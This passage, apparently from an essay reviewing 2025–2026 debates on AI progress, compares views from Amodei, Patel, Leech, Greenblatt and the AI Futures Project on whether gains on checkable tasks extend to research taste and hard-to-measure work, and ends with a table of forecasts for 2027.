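Patel replied that the emphasis on verification suggests a lack of faith in generalisation, since people get better at both verifiable and unverifiable work. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) had already discussed the industry that builds environments to teach models to use a web browser or Excel. He argued that this effort is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that human-level AI is not imminent if they won't. Amodei answered that developers build these environments to produce generalisation and are not trying to cover every skill, just as they were not trying to train GPT-2 on every possible sentence.

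The existence of these environments shows that transfer is incomplete, but not that it is weak. Suppose a model succeeds at 20% of spreadsheet tasks, would reach 70% through training on other things, and would reach 90% with a spreadsheet environment. Training on other things would then produce 50 of the 70 percentage points gained with the environment, a high transfer ratio of 71%. The environment would still cut the remaining failures by two-thirds, from 30% of tasks to 10%, and a company with paying customers would probably buy it.

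Patel's point that models can't learn on the job as people do is harder to answer. Patel uses models to pick the best clips from a transcript and rates the results about seven out of ten, but can't coach a model over months as one would coach a human editor. Amodei pointed out that coding models get most of what a new employee would need by reading the existing code. Patel thought coding was unusual in this respect because so much of the relevant knowledge is already written down. Most of an editor's sense of what an audience likes is not recorded anywhere. Amodei guessed that in one to three years AI would match an editor with six months' experience, and called this a hunch with about even odds.

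In 2023 Amodei told Patel that within three years a model would be hard to tell from a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. Patel agrees that this came true, but he had assumed that such a model would also automate large parts of office work, which it did not.

*On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* sides with Amodei but says that models, though they often work well outside the range of their training, work less well there than inside it. It adds that more work is verifiable than people think, because many large jobs break down into parts that a program can check. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, doubts that such parts make up the whole job. Narayanan expects AI to take over anything people understand well enough to specify as a task, while people keep the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise. If so, even automating every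 task in a profession would leave a human bottleneck.

Breadth could also work as Amodei expects without speeding up progress. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale* (2025) argues that better environments will drive a substantial part of progress, but that steady trends already consist of many such advances. A forecaster who extends the trend and then adds further progress for better environments would count them twice.

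### Leech's reading of 2025

Gavin Leech drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the same widening of training. In *AI in 2025* (2025), Leech wrote that models had become much more impressive during the year but not proportionally more useful. They had improved at some of the things developers optimised for, such as coding, vision and benchmarks, but not hugely at the rest. Leech thought this was consistent with training that brings more tasks "in-distribution", meaning similar to the training tasks, without generalising very far.

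Leech also guessed, with low confidence, that apparent progress divides into four equal parts: real general improvement, test material that leaked into the training data, tuning to benchmarks, and reinforcement learning on a narrow set of useful tasks. If so, only 2.5 points of a ten-point gain would reflect general ability. Another 2.5 would be useful to customers who need the tasks targeted by reinforcement learning.

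Some of Leech's own evidence supports the opposite view. The three measures Leech distrusted least showed progress at least as fast in 2025 as before. One of them, ADeLe, rates models on 18 abilities. If developers had been trading some abilities for others, models' scores should have become much more uneven, but the spread rose only from 0.83 for o1 to 0.89 for o3, and two of the 18 abilities declined. Leech also thought models had become much better at following instructions, which requires them to infer what people mean. Real progress may also have been hidden in unreleased models, or concentrated in AI research, where most users wouldn't notice it.

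The results of 2026 count heavily against one version of Leech's reading. Leech had described the mathematics of 2025 as new implications of existing facts and techniques, usually found with considerable human steering. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), the prediction seemed to have failed with five months of the year left, although scoring it was more ambiguous than Cotra had assumed. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, further evidence that models had generalised to much harder mathematics.

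The claim that models succeed only on in-distribution tasks can never fail if every success is classed as in-distribution afterwards. One could class the proof that way, in a broad sense, because it combined known techniques. To test the claim, researchers would need to say beforehand which tasks lie outside the training. Ritchie and colleagues came close to doing so when they trained a model only on office work and found that it had improved at software engineering.

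Leech's reading has held up better for work that nobody can check automatically. GPT-5.2's prose got worse while its reasoning improved, and newer models were no better than older ones at anticipating researchers' ideas. The main exception is that models kept getting better at judging philosophical arguments, even without an answer key. Results on freelance projects suggest that models have also become more useful since Leech wrote.

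### Taste and control over exploration

Amodei and Leech both draw the important line between tasks that have a check and tasks that don't. Another view is that the line belongs elsewhere, because people acquire taste without reliable checks. A novelist learns from a few reviews and the opinions of friends, and a scientist learns from experiments that fail for unclear reasons. This feedback is noisy, but people judge their work mostly by their own sense of quality, and the feedback only has to keep that sense roughly accurate. On this view, models lack taste because they have so little control over what they explore before they get any feedback.

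Training improved how the chess program AlphaZero evaluated positions, but it could not change how the program searched through possible moves, because programmers had fixed that. A human player can adopt a new concept, such as king safety, and think in those terms from then on. Language models are freer than AlphaZero because they choose their own lines of reasoning. But in pretraining they only predict text that others wrote, and in reinforcement learning they mostly attempt problems that others chose.

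The argument is that training strengthens only the abilities a learner used to produce the result. For example, a child can learn how to carry out a science project whether or not it was assigned, but learns which questions are worth asking only by choosing the question. In a classic experiment, one kitten walked around a chamber while another rode through the same scenes in a small carriage. Only the kitten that walked developed normal coordination between sight and movement.

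This would explain why models in Kanke's test proposed many valuable experiments but chose poorly among them. If it is right, adding more verifiable tasks will improve execution but do little for taste, while letting models choose questions and learn from the results would help even if the feedback were noisy. Introducing this kind of training late might not be enough, because pretraining has by then committed most of the network to predicting text.

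The evidence for this consists mostly of analogies. The kittens' coordination is very different from literary judgement, and AlphaZero became far stronger than any human player even though it did not control its own search. The claim that noisy feedback is good enough also depends on the kind of noise. If each reviewer's error is random and independent, the average of 100 reviews has a tenth of the error of a single review. But if all the reviewers overrate ornate prose, averaging more reviews won't remove the bias, and the experiments on reward models show that training readily exploits such biases.

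Small models have also improved at fiction and at judging arguments, even though they didn't choose their own projects. But those abilities involve recognising good work, and the argument is most plausible for the ability to choose a direction. Researchers could test it directly by giving two copies of a model the same budget and feedback, and letting only one choose its projects.

### Long projects that are cheap to check

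Greenblatt doesn't expect judgement to transfer well, but thinks AI could automate much of AI research anyway. Greenblatt's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Redwood Research, April 2026) concerns software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Greenblatt estimated that public models already had a time horizon of between a month and several years on such tasks, about 20 times longer than on METR's tests. Greenblatt expected this horizon to grow to years or decades by the end of 2026, but expected the tasks that models complete 90% of the time to be only hours or days long.

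On this account, verifiability helps because developers can train models on the task and the model can test its own work as it goes. Suppose a project has 50 steps and a model has a 10% chance of making a serious mistake at each step. Without checks, it finishes only 0.5% of projects without a serious mistake. If its tests catch 95% of the mistakes and it fixes those, it finishes 78% of projects with no serious mistakes left.

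Greenblatt guesses that this second benefit is the larger one. Tasks that developers can score during training but a model can't check for itself seem closer in difficulty to hard-to-check work than to fully checkable work. If that's right, much of the models' lead on checkable projects comes from the chance to keep correcting errors, and there would be no reason to expect that part of the lead on tasks that don't allow this.

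Greenblatt tested models on two software projects that would have taken people between 3 and 30 years. The models completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. On an AI research task whose existing solution was already well optimised, they made only a few days' to a little over a week's progress. They were poor at finding ideas and choosing which to pursue, and spent most of the time on small adjustments.

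Greenblatt's explanation is that taste comes mainly from pretraining or from reinforcement learning in the same field, and doesn't currently generalise well between fields. He guesses that pretraining improves perhaps two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole, so taste should improve at about that slower rate in fields without much direct training. This is one of the few numerical estimates of the gap from someone who works with the models every day, but it rests on personal impressions.

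It may not delay automation by the same factor. Greenblatt thinks much of AI research requires fast, careful engineering more than brilliant ideas, and that models can make up for some bad choices by doing more work. Greenblatt gave a 30% chance that by the end of 2028 the leading company would be better off losing all its human researchers than going back to the AI of 2020, and a 26% chance that losing them would slow progress by only about 5%. Before the spring's results, Greenblatt had put the chance of full automation by that date at around 15%.

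Greenblatt also thought that time horizons on ordinary tasks inside AI companies were only two or three times shorter than on METR's tests, and that the gap was not growing rapidly. Naam's November figures of 33 and 41 times are far larger. The comparisons differ in method, because Naam used an 80% success rate and estimated the benchmark horizons from a general index, but Naam's figures still make Greenblatt's look doubtful.

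### How the AI Futures Project extrapolates research taste

Forecasts from the AI Futures Project used to depend on METR's time horizons. By August 2026 the group preferred a measure called coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. As Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, nobody knows what time horizon a model would need to replace those programmers. Their simple model assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially, which gives

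months remaining = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median values were an uplift of 2 in August, a required uplift of 20, and a doubling time of five months. These give 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which is May 2028. Uplift is closer to real usefulness than a benchmark score is, but estimates of it come largely from employees' reports. If the true uplift in August was 1.3, the same formula gives February 2029.

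On November 5, METR published an assessment of the pace of progress at Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from it that Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as in the past and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the extra speed, which amounts to a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone. In August, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4% under even the group's most aggressive model. All the forecasters now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

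Research taste is central to these forecasts. In its model, the group measures taste in standard deviations among human researchers and assumes that AI gains about three for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. Three standard deviations separate the median researcher from roughly the best in 740. At twice the 2025 pace, an AI model would gain that much in six months. A straight-line extrapolation of taste gives a date of July or September 2027 for the superhuman researcher, while extrapolating employees' reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028.

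The extrapolation assumes a great deal of spillover, because research taste would have to speed up along with performance on checkable tests. METR measured the acceleration with an internal Anthropic index, which rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 afterwards. It estimated the acceleration at 1.9 times, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about question difficulty. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), most of the tests in the index have clear goals and verifiable results. Kanke's results and those of Zhong and colleagues give little support for assuming that taste keeps pace with such tests, though Anthropic's test of next steps gives some.

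ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, shows how much depends on this assumption. The post adapts the group's model by splitting research taste in two. One part is knowing which small experiments will still work at full scale, which a company can check by running them. The other is knowing whether a better score on the company's own metrics will make the model more valuable in real use, which is much harder to check. If both improve by three standard deviations a year, AI surpasses top experts at virtually everything in June 2027. If the second improves by only 0.5, the date is February 2029.

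A sixfold cut in the growth of hard-to-measure judgement therefore adds only 20 months in this model, because everything else keeps accelerating. That is still a long time for anyone preparing for such systems, but it is not a permanent ceiling. Both 0.5 and 3 are assumptions. Greenblatt's guess that taste lags by a factor of two to three would replace the 0.5 with a figure between 1 and 1.5.

Any such model also needs an assumption about the value of research taste beyond the human range. If every three standard deviations of taste make a researcher's experiments 3.7 times as valuable, nine would make them about 50 times as valuable. Data on human researchers can't show whether the pattern continues that far.

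Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that AI is speeding up AI research but objects to what the forecasters infer from it. METR's report covers the automation of AI research at one company and contains no evidence on whether AI that excels at AI research would soon excel at everything else. People with longer forecasts mostly dispute this step from AI research to other fields. They expect hard-to-measure tasks, or a shortage of data from those fields, to slow progress. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but doesn't argue for it.

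Tadepalli also thinks AI may account for less of the acceleration. If Anthropic's computing power for experiments grew at twice its usual rate, that alone could speed up progress by a factor of 1.24. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made their work up to 12 times faster. Even an actual sevenfold speed-up would mean, by Tadepalli's calculation, that the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its leading models. When OpenAI's researchers were asked about a similar trade, their answers implied a speed-up of about 1.3. But they were comparing the newest models with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI, so that figure leaves out any speed-up from GPT-5.2 itself.

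### Forecasts for 2027

These forecasts are hard to compare because they use different milestones. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, warns that changing the definition of powerful AI can easily double or triple someone's median forecast. The table therefore lists each view with its own milestone. Leech and Narayanan give no dates, and the argument about exploration doesn't include any, so these entries are inferred from the reasoning behind each view.

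| View | Checkable work in 2027 | Hard-to-measure work in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | AI does software engineering from start to finish by early 2027 or 2028 | Improves as training widens, with about even odds of a "country of geniuses" by early 2029 |
| Patel, in December 2025 | Improves skill by skill as developers build environments | People keep jobs that take months of feedback to learn, unless models start to learn on the job |
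| Leech | Improves fast wherever developers train | Improves little without direct training |
| Control over exploration | Keeps improving | Taste stays weak unless models choose their own projects in training |
| Narayanan | AI takes over whatever people can specify | People still do the work between tasks |
| Greenblatt, in April 2026 | AI often completes projects that would take people years | Taste improves more slowly, and full automation of AI research is less than 26% likely |
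| Lifland and colleagues | Progress continues at the recent pace or faster | A superhuman AI researcher is likely, with a 35–65% chance of AI that beats top experts at nearly everything |
| ronbodkin | Progress continues to accelerate | Judgement of real value lags, which delays AI that beats top experts until 2029 |

Some of these views have probably changed since METR's report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, notes that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Greenblatt's odds also predate the report. Recent forecasting errors on checkable work have mostly been underestimates, which is a reason to take the faster forecasts in the middle column seriously. Those errors are much weaker evidence about the last column, where hardly anyone has made a forecast precise enough to score. Every row allows for large gains on checkable work in 2027, so another year of rising benchmark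 scores would not show which view is right.
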